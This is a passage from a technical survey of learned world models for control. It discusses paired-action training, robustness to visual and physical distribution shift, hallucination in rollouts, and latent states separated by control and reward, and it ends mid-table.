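In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a plane. Resani and Shi gave their models the positions of the agent and the block, the block's angle, and three nuisance slots. In training, the nuisances had a correlation of 0.95 with how the agent made contact with the block. The readings of the physical variables were noisy, with an error of 18 pixels for the block's position. As in the earlier least-squares calculation, having a noisy reading of the true cause and a clean reading of a nuisance favours relying on the nuisance.

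When the correlation reversed, the prediction error of a model trained only on recorded transitions rose to 2.9 times its earlier value. The error of a model that sends the action to the agent's slot and learns which slots can influence each other rose to 3.1 times its earlier value, so specifying where the action enters gave no protection. That model's error in predicting the difference an action makes hardly changed (1.02 times), so the nuisance had damaged the part of the prediction that is the same for every action.

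### Training on the difference between two actions

Do-JEPA changes the training data and adds losses that use them:

1. Save the full state of the simulator, including its contact data and its random-number state.
2. Run it forward with an action $a$ and encode the result as $z^{a}$.
3. Restore the saved state and run it again with a reference action $a_\varnothing$, usually "do nothing". The surroundings, the noise and all later actions are identical. Encode the result as $z^{a_\varnothing}$.
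4. Run the predictor twice from the same history, once with each action, and train the difference between its predictions to match the measured difference.

The last step uses the effect loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \|\widehat{\Delta z} - \Delta z\|^2, \qquad \Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing}.$$

Subtracting one code from the other removes anything that adds the same amount to both. In the rotated state of the block scene, a push has the same effect at any brightness, so the lamp's contribution cancels. In the curved mixture $(p, q)$, the effect of a push depends on the brightness. With the block at 0.4, a push of 0.1 changes the code by (0.055, 0.033) when the light is at 0.1 and by (0.085, 0.056) when it is at 0.4. Paired training therefore does not unmix a state, and in the curved case the model still needs pairs recorded under different lights.

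Extra data alone could explain any improvement, so Resani and Shi trained a control, Aug, on both branches as ordinary examples, without comparing them. The difference between the two methods is easy to write down. Let $e_a$ and $e_\varnothing$ be the prediction errors on the two branches. If both count equally, Aug minimises

$$\|e_a\|^2 + \|e_\varnothing\|^2 = \tfrac12\|e_a + e_\varnothing\|^2 + \tfrac12\|e_a - e_\varnothing\|^2.$$

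The last term is half the effect loss. Adding $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$ with weight 0.5, as in one of the pixel experiments, doubles the weight on errors in the action's effect and leaves the weight on shared errors unchanged. This would not help a model that could fit everything, and a model with limited capacity gives up some accuracy on what both branches have in common. The results below include that drop in accuracy.

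Four more losses use the same recordings. If a push hits object 2 on the ring, object 2 moves in the first step, object 3 starts moving in the second and object 4 in the third, while object 1 and the nuisances do not respond.

- The support loss trains the action mask $m$ to match each slot's share $y_i$ of the squared response in the first step, with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\sum_i y_i \log m_i$. Here all of the share belongs to object 2.
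- The propagation loss uses the order in which slots begin to respond. It trains the gates, which control what passes from one slot to another, to open from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4.
- The invariance loss pushes the predicted effect on object 1 and the nuisances to zero and closes the gates into them.
- The context loss uses "context twins", copies of a scene in which only the nuisance differs, and penalises any change in the predicted effect.

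### What the losses recover when the variables are separate

On the ring, the effect loss alone did not move the action mask to the right slot. The effect can enter through a nuisance and still reach the right object in the message-passing step, so this loss accepts any entry point. The support loss supplied the missing information. These are the results on the reversed test data for one training run:

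| Model | Direct target found | Mask weight on nuisances | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action enters every slot | – | – | 0.0031 |
| Same, with effect loss | – | – | 0.0027 |
| Sparse mask | 0% | 100% | 0.0087 |
| Sparse mask, effect loss | 0% | 100% | 0.0086 |
| Sparse mask, effect and support losses | 99.95% | 0.008% | 0.0034 |

Resani and Shi also lowered the mask's temperature, which sharpens its weights, but only in the last model, so part of the improvement may come from that change.

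Without the propagation loss, most gates stayed open. With it, the gates for the ring's four links, and no others, were above 0.5 in each of three runs. The predicted effect on the nuisances fell to almost nothing, but the error in the direct effect was about four times that of the ungated model with the support loss. Most of that increase came with the gates and the invariance loss, before the propagation loss was added.

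The propagation labels depend on how often the camera records. If two stages of the motion fall between frames, a chain from A to B to C looks the same as A acting on B and C directly. The $F_1$ score for recovering single links (1 is perfect) fell from 0.999 to 0.549 with two stages per frame and to 0.337 with four, while the prediction error stayed the same.

In Push-T with noisy readings, Resani and Shi used context twins to remove the shortcut. On two training runs not used to choose the loss weight, error under the reversed correlation fell by 44% and 55%, while error under the training conditions rose by about 4%. A weight 20 times larger closed 97% of the gap between the two conditions but raised error under the training conditions by 19%. Some loss of accuracy under the training conditions is expected, because the nuisance helps prediction there.

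### From pixels

Resani and Shi then fine-tuned the released LeWorldModel network for Push-T on 10,000 pairs of rollouts, with images as the only observations. They planted no nuisance in these data, so the experiment tests the effect loss without a false correlation. The error in the predicted latent effect was 28.4% lower than with Aug.

The gain was smaller in physical units and depended on the training actions. Half the training pairs came from actions chosen to move the block. On new pairs with randomly drawn actions, the paired model's error in predicting the block's movement, counted only where the block moved, was 3% higher than the control's. When both methods trained on sequences of the expert's actions, the paired model's error on similar sequences was 13.5% lower than the control's.

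The CausalWorld experiment, in which a simulated robot hand pushes a block, comes closer to the original question. In training, a visual cue that had no influence on the physics had a correlation of about 0.9 with the effect of the action. Resani and Shi generated the benchmark three times, trained a network from scratch with and without the effect loss, and separately fine-tuned already trained control networks. The table gives the average change relative to Aug. "Effect error" counts only pairs in which the choice of action affected the block, and "factual error" is the error in the block's predicted position.

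| Test condition | Effect error, from scratch | Factual error, from scratch | Effect error, fine-tuned | Factual error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue reversed | −3.9% | +52.8% | −8.9% | −0.9% |
| Heavier block, cue uninformative | −20.3% | +51.5% | −13.4% | −0.8% |
| Heavier block, cue reversed | −19.5% | +51.1% | −13.3% | −1.0% |

The first row is the cleanest test of a planted correlation because only the cue changes, and it has the smallest reduction in effect error. When training started from scratch, even that reduction appeared in only two of the three benchmarks. Most of the benefit came when mass and friction changed. The effect loss made the predicted effects about 66% less sensitive to the cue in the latent space, but the block's predicted movement did not improve as much.

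Training from scratch increased the error in predicting the block's actual position by about 50%. Cutting the effect weight to a quarter of its value reduced that increase to about 10% and kept roughly two thirds of the gain under changed physics. Fine-tuning instead of training from scratch eliminated the increase.

Planning did not improve. Fine-tuning the released LeWorldModel planner on the pairs cut its success rate from 94% to 54%, and the control fell to 58%. Adding a small module that leaves the do-nothing prediction unchanged avoided this drop, but the success rate over 600 episodes was 87.7%, compared with 87.8% for the original planner.

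### Why a general invariance penalty failed

The context loss worked when the variables were given but not on learned latents. In CausalWorld it cut the latents' sensitivity to the cue by a further 46–47%, but it raised the factual error by about a third compared with the effect loss alone, and the effect error by 7–15%.

Resani and Shi traced the failure to a mismatch between distances in the latent space and distances in the world. They fitted a linear decoder from the 192-dimensional code to the physical variables and found that two latent directions carried about 99.8% of the decoded physical error. The context loss, however, weights all directions equally. If a change of cue shifts the predicted effect by 0.1 along each of the 192 directions, the penalty is 1.92, of which the two physical directions contribute 0.02. A network can therefore remove 99% of the penalty while leaving the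 predicted motion of the block as sensitive to the cue as before.

A variant that applied the penalty only to the predictor also left 10–19% more error in those two directions. The penalty could be weighted by physical importance, but finding the directions required labels for the physical state, which a world model trained on video does not have.

In a version of Push-T with images and frozen slots, Aug, which simply treats the twins as ordinary training examples, had a lower factual error than the full Do-JEPA objective (24.9 pixels against 27.2), and its predicted block movements varied less with the nuisance. Do-JEPA was better at predicting whether the block would respond at all.

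### Pairs need a simulator that can be restored

Measuring an action's effect this way requires returning to exactly the same state. In an early version of the Push-T benchmark, Resani and Shi restored the positions of the bodies but not the simulator's record of their contacts, and repeated runs of the same action differed by 1.6 units. On a real table, two attempts differ in both starting state and noise, so the difference between their outcomes includes more than the effect of the action.

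Other groups with access to a simulator have used paired or newly simulated outcomes to address a related problem, in which models do not learn what actions do. In *UWM-JEPA*, Radha and Goktas (2026) trained a model whose dynamics are the sum of a base term and an action term. When the targets came from recorded trajectories, the action term shrank to about 3% of the base term, because the targets already contained the action's effect and the predictor could match them without using the action. When the simulator generated the targets under freshly drawn actions, the two terms were equal in size.

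Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, also trained on the measured difference between the outcomes of two actions, to make up for recordings where the action barely varies within a given state. They point out that this difference alone is not enough for planning. Suppose two pushes would leave the block at 4 and 5, and the goal is 4.4, so the first push is better. If a model predicts both outcomes 0.3 too low, at 3.7 and 4.7, the difference is still exactly right but the planner picks the second push. Their model therefore keeps the ordinary prediction loss on the recorded action. Unlike Do-JEPA, it planned more successfully than LeWorldModel, by up to 14%, and adding 1,024 action pairs helped more than adding 1.2 million steps of recorded behaviour. Their tasks did not involve a planted nuisance, and part of the gain came from another added loss, which requires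 the model to recover the previous state.

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) propose a substitute for pairs when none are available. They train an ordinary diffusion world model, infer the noise that would have produced the frame that actually followed, and generate the frame again from that noise with a different action. This holds the randomness fixed without restoring the environment. However, the model still learns the action's effect from recordings, so if that effect is correlated with the wrong variable in the recordings, the generated frames will probably reflect the same error.

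### What a planted correlation can establish

In the ring and in Push-T with given variables, each nuisance had its own slots, and the models still relied on the nuisance or sent the action into it. Attributing an effect to the wrong variable is therefore enough to cause failure, even when the state is disentangled. Testing whether a mixed state makes the failure worse would require comparing the same planted correlation in a separated state and in a mixed copy, which Resani and Shi did not do.

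The experimenter also chooses the strength of the correlation, which greatly affects the damage. In the least-squares example, a training correlation of 0.95 gave an error of 1.94 after reversal. A correlation of 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, barely worse than the 0.20 of a predictor that ignores the nuisance. These experiments therefore cannot show how often real training data contain correlations strong enough to matter.

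There is some evidence that such correlations arise without anyone planting them. In the first version of the CausalWorld benchmark, the way Resani and Shi sampled scenes let a classifier guess whether the block would respond without seeing the outcome, with an AUROC of 0.834 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They rebuilt the benchmark and no longer counted the earlier results as evidence. In a driving experiment that de Haan and colleagues cite, a policy that also received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better on held-out data than a policy without them, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

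Such problems also occur on physical robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) covers a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, either sideways or upwards depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background colour. When the background was fixed at the colour associated with the sideways pull, the policy succeeded 44% of the time, and rebalancing the demonstrations raised this to 84%. This correlation was also deliberate, but the remedy required no simulator. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists unplanned cases, such as policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint, and notes that each has needed its own fix or costly extra labels from an expert.

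For world models, the closest evidence comes from *AnyGoal*, which replaced the recorded action with other actions while holding the state fixed. In four tasks with goal-directed recordings, the model's predictions changed less in states where the goal left little variation in the recorded actions. In Push-T, for instance, an agent far from the block almost always moves towards it, so the agent's position already predicts its next move. We would expect a weak response if the model had learned the usual behaviour instead of the action's effect, though a weak response does not prove that a prediction is wrong.

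## Tests of trained world models in unseen conditions

Conditions can also change when no one has deliberately built a correlation into the training data, as when someone replaces a lamp, repaints a wall or waxes the table. Researchers imitate such changes by training agents in one set of conditions and testing them zero-shot, without further training, in others. Performance often falls steeply, but a latent state that mixes causal factors is only one of several possible reasons.

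### Clean training, distracted testing

*VIGOR* (Park, Myung et al., 2026) trained agents on clean scenes and then varied seven visual features: the colour of the agent's body, the colour of the background, a video playing behind the scene, the camera's position, and the position, colour and movement of the light. Six tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC) and four from Robosuite, in which a simulated robot arm opens a door, lifts a cube, fits a nut onto a peg or inserts a peg into a hole.

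The returns below are means over ten training runs, measured only in the changed conditions. The model-free agents learn which actions lead to high reward without learning to predict the environment.

| Agent | Kind | DMC | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | model-free, images shifted by a few pixels | 626 | 41 |
| SRM | model-free, parts of the image spectrum masked | 752 | 92 |
| TD-MPC2 | world model | 599 | 40 |
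| DreamerV3 | world model | 635 | 64 |
| HRSSM | DreamerV3 variant meant to keep only task-relevant content | 663 | 45 |
| VIGOR on TD-MPC2 | world model with consistency losses | 778 | 132 |
| VIGOR on DreamerV3 | world model with consistency losses | 768 | 98 |

Park and colleagues plot the clean scores but do not tabulate them, so the exact average drop is unknown. In the plots, TD-MPC2's normalised score is about 0.32 under the hardest changes to the colour of the background or light, and about 0.05 under the hardest background videos. In a separate experiment with a tenth of the training steps, it had the best score of any agent in clean scenes, about 0.80, but fell to the middle of the ranking when the scenes changed.

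### Do errors grow inside the model?

Park and colleagues argue that world models have a weakness that model-free agents lack. A strange image moves the latent code outside the region the model saw in training. The dynamics model then feeds this code back into itself, so the error compounds over the rollout.

An error in the latent state can grow or shrink during prediction, depending on the dynamics. Suppose a new lamp shifts one latent coordinate by 0.1. If each prediction step multiplies the difference between two states by 1.5, the error is about 0.34 after the three steps that TD-MPC2 plans ahead. If each step multiplies the difference by 0.8, the error shrinks to about 0.05.

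TD-MPC2 compares rollouts before every action, so errors in them can directly change what it does. DreamerV3 uses rollouts only to train its policy network, which at test time chooses each action from the current RSSM state. A displaced code can lead to a bad action immediately, and the recurrent network also carries part of the displacement into the next recurrent state, so the error can build up over real time steps.

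In changed conditions, DreamerV3, a plain world model, does no worse than DrQ-v2, a plain model-free agent, which suggests that this extra route for errors is not a large handicap. DreamerV3's mean is slightly higher on DMC, where the confidence intervals overlap, and clearly higher on Robosuite. One task, Finger Spin, lowers DreamerV3's DMC mean, with a score of 268 against 722 for DrQ-v2. On the other five DMC tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 709, DrQ-v2 607 and TD-MPC2 590.

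TD-MPC2 gives the claim more support. It was among the strongest agents in clean scenes but had the lowest mean of the baselines in changed ones, so its performance dropped a lot. However, it was only 4% below DrQ-v2 on DMC and level with it on Robosuite, and the two agents differ in much more than planning. A cleaner test would vary how far ahead a single trained TD-MPC2 agent plans under a changed background. Park and colleagues varied the horizon from 3 to 10 steps, but only for VIGOR, and they reported training curves instead of scores in unseen conditions.

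### Training the model to ignore appearance

VIGOR adds no new structure to the latent state. It alters the training images and adds losses that make the codes and predictions agree across the alterations:

1. Shift every image in the batch by a few pixels. Blend half of the shifted images with an unrelated photograph, at equal weight.
2. Encode the mixed batch and roll the dynamics model forward from these codes.
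3. Train each predicted code to match the code of the later image, which has been shifted but not blended.
4. Train the encoder to give the blended and unblended versions of an image the same code, up to its length.

The third step replaces TD-MPC2's ordinary prediction loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DC}} = \|\hat z^{m}_{t+h} - \mathrm{sg}(z^{w}_{t+h})\|^2,$$

where $m$ marks rollouts from the mixed batch, $w$ marks images that were only shifted, and $h$ counts the steps ahead. In the block scene, the model might start from a table overlaid with a forest and would have to predict the codes of the plain table.

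Park and colleagues removed parts of the method on two tasks from each benchmark. The scores are percentages of the full method's return:

| Version | DMC | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Neither consistency loss | 76% | 33% |
| Encoder loss only | 89% | 46% |
| Dynamics loss only | 93% | 88% |
| Shifted images only, no photographs | 83% | 47% |
| Photographs on every image | 62% | 79% |

The dynamics loss matters most on Robosuite, which fits the idea that errors grow during prediction. But this loss also sends gradients into the encoder, so part of its benefit may come from steadier codes. In two-dimensional projections of the codes for Walker Walk, distracted images still had displaced codes with the dynamics loss alone, though the rollouts that followed were more compact than without it. This is at most weak evidence that the loss helps prediction directly, because such projections distort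 distances.

In the DreamerV3 version, the consistency loss replaces the two KL terms described earlier. Let $Q^w$ be the posterior for images that were only shifted, and $Q^m$ and $P^m$ the posterior and prior for the mixed batch. The new terms are

$$\mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(Q^w)\,\|\,P^m\,] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}[\,Q^m\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(Q^w)\,],$$

with the original weights and the same floor of 1 nat. The decoder also has to rebuild the unblended image from a state that may have come from a blended one. Storing the photograph no longer lowers the reconstruction loss, whereas in ordinary DreamerV3 it would.

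These changes raised DreamerV3's mean return by 21% on DMC, where every task improved, and by 53% on Robosuite. The Robosuite gain came mainly from door opening, where the return rose from 35 to 175, while lifting fell from 24 to 13 and the peg task hardly changed. The gain in robustness came with lower returns in clean scenes on Cheetah Run and door opening at the end of training. Park and colleagues report no ablation of this version, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the new decoder target.

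VIGOR shows that a world model can become much more robust without a loss term that separates causal factors. Mixing may still have been harmful beforehand. A code that no longer responds to the lamp can't mix the lamp with the block's position, so training for invariance removes this kind of mixing along with the irrelevant content. The positions of the block and gripper may still share every coordinate. Park and colleagues did not measure either kind of mixing.

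HRSSM helps explain why the altered images matter. It has a loss meant to discard task-irrelevant information, yet its DMC mean excluding Finger Spin is 649, below DreamerV3's 709. The background never changes in a clean training scene, so such a loss has little irrelevant variation to learn from. Adding photographs supplies variation that the model can learn to ignore.

Robustness also depended on which variations the training images contained. When Park and colleagues replaced the photographs with random convolutions, which mostly alter colour and texture, their agent stayed competitive under colour changes but did much worse with background videos. None of the training alterations imitated camera rotation, and every agent's performance, including VIGOR's, fell sharply when they rotated the camera. This suggests that an encoder fails mainly on kinds of images it wasn't trained on. Entanglement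 could make these failures worse, but even a perfectly disentangled encoder might give the wrong position from an angle it had never seen.

### Unfamiliar goals and unfamiliar colours in Push-T

A change in behaviour can be a larger problem than a change in appearance. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel-v1*, tested DINO-WM on Push-T. DINO-WM uses a frozen image encoder, pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and learns only the predictor. It reached 94% of goals taken from an expert's recordings, but only 12% of goals taken from the recordings of a random policy. The scenes looked the same in both tests, but different behaviour had produced the starting points and goals.

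The same paper lists success rates of 10 to 20% when the colour of an object or the background changes, next to the 94% for expert goals. This comparison makes the effect of colour look much larger than it was. The later paper on *stable-worldmodel* gives the same scores and states that the tests used random-policy recordings, where DINO-WM reached only 20% of goals with no change in colour. It also tested LeWorldModel and PLDM, another JEPA, which prevents collapse with several extra loss terms:

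| Push-T condition | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert goals | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random-policy goals | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| + new agent colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| + new block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| + new background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| + target outline moved | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| + new agent shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |

The scores for changed scenes come in steps of two percentage points, which suggests 50 attempts each. With so few attempts, even DINO-WM's drop from 20% to 10% under a new background could be chance. Its clearest drop is between expert and random goals, which colour can't explain.

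A new background colour cut the success rate of LeWorldModel and PLDM from 51% to 6%, although it has no effect on how the block moves. Moving the target outline also lowered their success, even though a goal image defined the task and the outline no longer mattered. LeWorldModel kept a high success rate when the new background was close to the original white or to the green of the target outline, but failed on strong reds, blues and purples. The platform's developers suggest that the model relies on particular colour contrasts between background and objects.

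These results would be expected whether the model mixed colour and position in its code or stored colour separately. As in the earlier calculation, errors in a separate colour coordinate could change how LeWorldModel's planner ranks plans. An encoder could also return the wrong position when it sees an unfamiliar background. Telling these cases apart would require reading the position from the codes under each new colour and checking which coordinates moved.

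The platform's developers also compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans, using 256 attempts in each of four conditions for LeWorldModel and PLDM. The average error rose as the conditions became less familiar, but within each condition the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. If growing rollout errors were the main cause of failure, the failed plans should have had clearly larger errors.

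The measure may have missed the errors that affect planning, because it weights every direction in the latent space equally. In Resani and Shi's CausalWorld experiment, two of 192 directions accounted for almost all the error in the block's physical variables. The overlap is therefore evidence against using total latent error to predict failure, but errors may still compound in the few directions that a plan depends on.

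A different failure appeared when the developers trained TD-MPC2 on fixed expert recordings, without letting it act and learn from the results. It reached only 12% of goals on Push-T, though the same implementation learned well on control tasks when it could gather its own data. The states it visited quickly drifted away from those in the recordings. The developers suspect that its planner chose actions for which the predictor had no data and then trusted the resulting predictions. A model could separate every factor perfectly and still have this problem. (Push-T also features in a comparison of models with object slots, covered with the studies that vary the quality of the representation.)

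### Changed physics

A change in physics may not be visible in the images. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with DreamerV3 in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*. Their method, DALI, adds a network that compresses a short history of observations and actions into a context vector of eight numbers. They train this network to help predict the next observation, so the vector has to capture facts such as the strength of gravity. The world model's encoder receives the vector as an extra input.

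The DALI paper compared DALI with a DreamerV3 agent that also trained under varied physics but had no context vector. In Ball-in-Cup, the agents trained with gravity from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² and strings from 0.15 to 0.45 m long. The tests widened these ranges to 0.98 to 19.6 m/s² and 0.03 to 0.6 m. In Walker Walk, the paper varied gravity and the strength of the walker's actuators. Two further agents, both cRSSM, received the true physical values.

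Inside the training range, all the agents scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on a normalised scale. Their scores outside it were as follows. For DALI, each column gives the score of the better of two versions. The DreamerV3 values are calculated from the percentage gains that Röder and colleagues report.

| Agent | Ball-in-Cup, from state variables | Ball-in-Cup, from images | Walker Walk, from state variables |
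|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| cRSSM, true values given to the encoder | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| cRSSM, true values given throughout | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| DALI | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

DALI nearly doubled DreamerV3's very low score on Ball-in-Cup but improved on its Walker Walk score by only 4%. Röder and colleagues attribute DreamerV3's failure to a lack of capacity, because one fixed-size memory has to hold the episode's physics, the ball's motion and observation noise. They prove, under assumptions about how quickly an episode's past loses its influence, that a separate network can infer the physics from a short window of the episode. The proof does not show that inferring the physics improves returns.

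The cRSSM results show that missing information is only part of the problem. These agents received gravity and string length as separate, exact numbers, so these inputs were fully disentangled, but the agents still scored far lower outside the training range than inside it. Röder and colleagues suggest that they overfitted to the values seen in training. A network that has learned what to do at 14.7 m/s² has no firm basis for deciding what to do at 19.6 m/s², even if it represents gravity separately and exactly. Some of the test settings may also be hard for any agent. Comparing these agents with one trained on the extreme values would show how much of the drop was avoidable.

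DALI's context vector also mixed factors. Röder and colleagues found the coordinate whose change had the most detectable effect on imagined trajectories, and increased it by one standard deviation. The ball then swung as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger at the same time. For small swings, the period of a pendulum is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g},$$

with $L$ the length of the string and $g$ the strength of gravity. A string of 0.3 m under normal gravity has a period of 1.1 seconds. Halving the string or doubling gravity shortens it to 0.78 seconds in either case. A single number for the speed of the swing is therefore a sensible summary of both, and the network had a reason to learn it.

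Few studies of changed conditions have looked at mixing directly. In this one, the agent with a mixed context did better than the agents with separated values. This doesn't show that mixing helped, because the agents also differed in how they obtained the context and in how many numbers it had. It does show that DALI's gain didn't require separation and that separation wasn't enough to keep the cRSSM agents from failing.

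### Gaps in the training data

Many of these failures would be unsurprising if a world model were accurate only near the states and actions it had seen. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, defend this explanation. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, built much like Dreamer 4, on 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, with ten tasks held out. By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what the environment would do. They found three kinds:

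- The tokenizer misrepresents the current image. An unseen maze may come back with the agent and the goal in the right places but the walls of a maze from the training data.
- The dynamics model ignores the action. To detect this, they shuffle the actions within a batch and see whether the prediction error changes.
- A long rollout departs from the possible. In Pong, for instance, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

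They also propose three warning signals that need no labels. One decodes a predicted code into an image, encodes the image again, and measures how far the code has moved:

$$u_r = \|\hat z - \mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z))\|.$$

Another signal measures how much the prediction changes as the model denoises it, and the last measures how much predictions from different random seeds disagree. All three grow when a scene contains more motion, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical change between frames. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal tracked the rollouts' actual error.

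In the four tasks they mapped, the first signal was highest in states that rarely appeared in the recordings. This correlation doesn't show that scarce data raised the signal, because rare states may also be harder to predict. Their interventions are stronger evidence. The 20 tasks with the most frames supplied 26% of the data and the 20 with the fewest supplied 0.7%. When they sampled every task equally often, instead of every frame, all three signals fell and the rollouts improved. They also used the signals to choose which new data to collect, and 50 trajectories were enough to adapt the model to a task it had never seen.

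Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is inherently a matter of data coverage. Their experiments show that better coverage reduces hallucination when the architecture is fixed. But they did not vary the latent structure, and better coverage would help even if mixing were part of the cause.

The two explanations can work together, as in the earlier example of a network that learned pushes only in dim light. Suppose position and brightness are each divided into ten ranges. If position has its own coordinate and the network uses only that coordinate to predict a push, recordings that cover the ten positions under any light are enough. If the code is the curved mixture $(p, q)$, the effect of a push depends on both numbers, and the network may need examples of up to 100 combinations. Mixing could therefore leave gaps in a data set that would otherwise have adequate coverage. To test this,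 one would train the same predictor on separated and mixed versions of a state, with the same combinations missing from the data. None of the experiments in this section makes this comparison.

### When errors in the latent state help

*Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) treats world model learning as a random process and finds that, under certain conditions, modest errors in the latent codes act as regularisation and make the model more robust. Errors with non-zero drift, which push in a consistent direction, weaken this benefit and can make learning unstable.

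A linear predictor shows why random errors can help. Let it estimate a target $y$ as $wz$, and add noise $\varepsilon$ to the code with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of everything else. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w(z+\varepsilon) - y)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(wz-y)^2\bigr] + w^2\sigma^2.$$

Training with noise is the same as training without it and adding a penalty on large weights. This makes the predictor respond less strongly to small changes in the code.

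Errors accumulate more when they all point in the same direction. Suppose each step keeps 90% of the previous error and adds a new one. If the new error is always 0.1, the total approaches $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, but if it is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of only about 0.23. A new lamp is likely to cause errors in the same direction, because it alters every frame in a similar way. In DreamerV3, each displaced image could add to the error already in the memory.

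*Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* proposes Jacobian regularisation, which penalises how strongly the predicted state changes when the current state changes. In the example, cutting the share of the error that survives each step from 90% to 50% lowers the limit on accumulated error from 1 to 0.2. The paper reports less error propagation and faster learning, especially in tasks with long horizons. Too strong a penalty would make predictions too similar for states that really differ, such as a block just inside and just outside the square. Neither the theory nor the penalty depends on whether the latent coordinates correspond to separate causes.

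### Repairs at test time

Some methods correct a trained world model's states while it runs, without changing the model. *MEND* (2026) applies to models whose latent state is a grid of tokens, each describing a patch of the image. A detector scores each predicted state. When it flags a prediction, the method finds the tokens responsible and moves them step by step towards the set of valid codes, keeping the other tokens, the encoder and the predictor fixed. This works best if errors are local, and *MEND* reports that hallucinations become more concentrated in a few tokens as they grow. The flagged predictions can also serve as data for later fine-tuning.

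Other methods adapt the encoder instead. Park and colleagues cite PAD, a model-free method that keeps training its encoder on a self-supervised task after deployment. PAD needs experience in the new conditions, so its results are not zero-shot.

Correcting a code towards valid codes can't repair an error that is itself a valid code. If the tokenizer gives an unseen maze the code of a familiar one, decoding and re-encoding it may change almost nothing, and the agent then plans its route using the wrong layout of walls. The correction would also fail if a model placed the block on the left because the room was bright, since the code would describe an ordinary scene that differs from the real one.

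## Trials of latent states split by control and reward

Other researchers have changed training so that content the agent can ignore goes in a separate part of the latent state. They sort the content of a scene by whether the agent controls it and whether it affects the reward. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the four combinations with a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The movement scares away a bird, the weather determines how bright it is outside, and a plane crosses the sky. The table adds equivalents from the block scene, assuming that someone occasionally moves the target square.

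| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent controls it | Curtain; the block | Bird; the robot arm's shadow |
| Agent does not control it | Weather; the target square | Plane; the lamp |

A Dreamer-style model reconstructs the whole image from a single state, so its loss favours keeping all four kinds. The split is coarser than a fully factored state, because the block and the gripper belong to the same cell and may share all its coordinates.

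### Signal and noise in two models

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, began by measuring how much of a model's capacity irrelevant content uses. They trained Dreamer on Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, with half, one and two times the normal number of parameters. Size made little difference when the background was plain, but irrelevant features took up most of the model's capacity when it was complex.

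Their method, TIA, trains two latent models together, one for the task and one for distractors. Each produces its own image, and a learned mask combines the two into a reconstruction of the frame. The task model also predicts the reward. A separate predictor learns to predict the reward from the distractor model's features, while the distractor model is trained to make that predictor fail. Another loss trains the distractor model to reconstruct as much of the frame as it can by itself, so that it captures the background.

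These losses need careful balancing, because a distractor model that is too strong also captures the relevant content and leaves the policy nothing useful to learn from. The risk is greatest early in training, when a random policy earns few rewards and the adversarial loss has little signal to learn from. To check the result, Fu and colleagues tried to predict the reward from the distractor model's features and did no better than always guessing the average.

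That check can miss relevant content. Suppose an arm and a ball are each on the left or the right with equal probability, and the reward is 1 when they are on the same side. The arm's position alone does not predict the reward, so the distractor model could store that position and still pass. Wang and colleagues describe a failure of this kind in Reacher, where the reward depends on the distance between an arm and a randomly placed ball. TIA also handles a shaky camera badly, because the shaking moves the agent and the background together and no mask can separate them.

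### Dropping what the agent cannot control

Denoised MDPs divide the state by how its parts change. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent's task, made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.) Let $c_t$ be the part that the agent controls and $e_t$ a part that evolves by itself:

$$c_{t+1} \sim p(c_{t+1} \mid c_t, a_t), \qquad e_{t+1} \sim p(e_{t+1} \mid e_t), \qquad r_t = r_c(c_t) + r_e(e_t).$$

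The expected return is the expected sum of $r_c$ plus the expected sum of $r_e$. No action changes the second sum, so a policy that maximises the first also maximises the total. The agent can therefore ignore $e_t$ even though it affects the reward.

Many splits satisfy these equations, including one that puts everything into $c_t$. Wang and colleagues therefore make information in $c_t$ more expensive:

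$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\,(\mathrm{KL}_c + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}_e), \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

As in DreamerV3, the KL terms compare the code with its forecast. If $\beta$ is 0.25 and a video background has 8 nats of unpredictable detail per frame, storing that detail adds $8\alpha$ to the loss in $c_t$ but only $2\alpha$ in $e_t$, so training moves it to $e_t$. The agent's body usually stays in $c_t$, because the forecast of $e_t$ does not receive the actions and would miss the agent's movements.

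A fuller version has a third group for content like the bird. It took longer to train and sometimes did worse, so the main experiments used only the two groups above. The returns below are averages over three control tasks and five runs.

| Condition | Dreamer | TIA | Denoised MDP |
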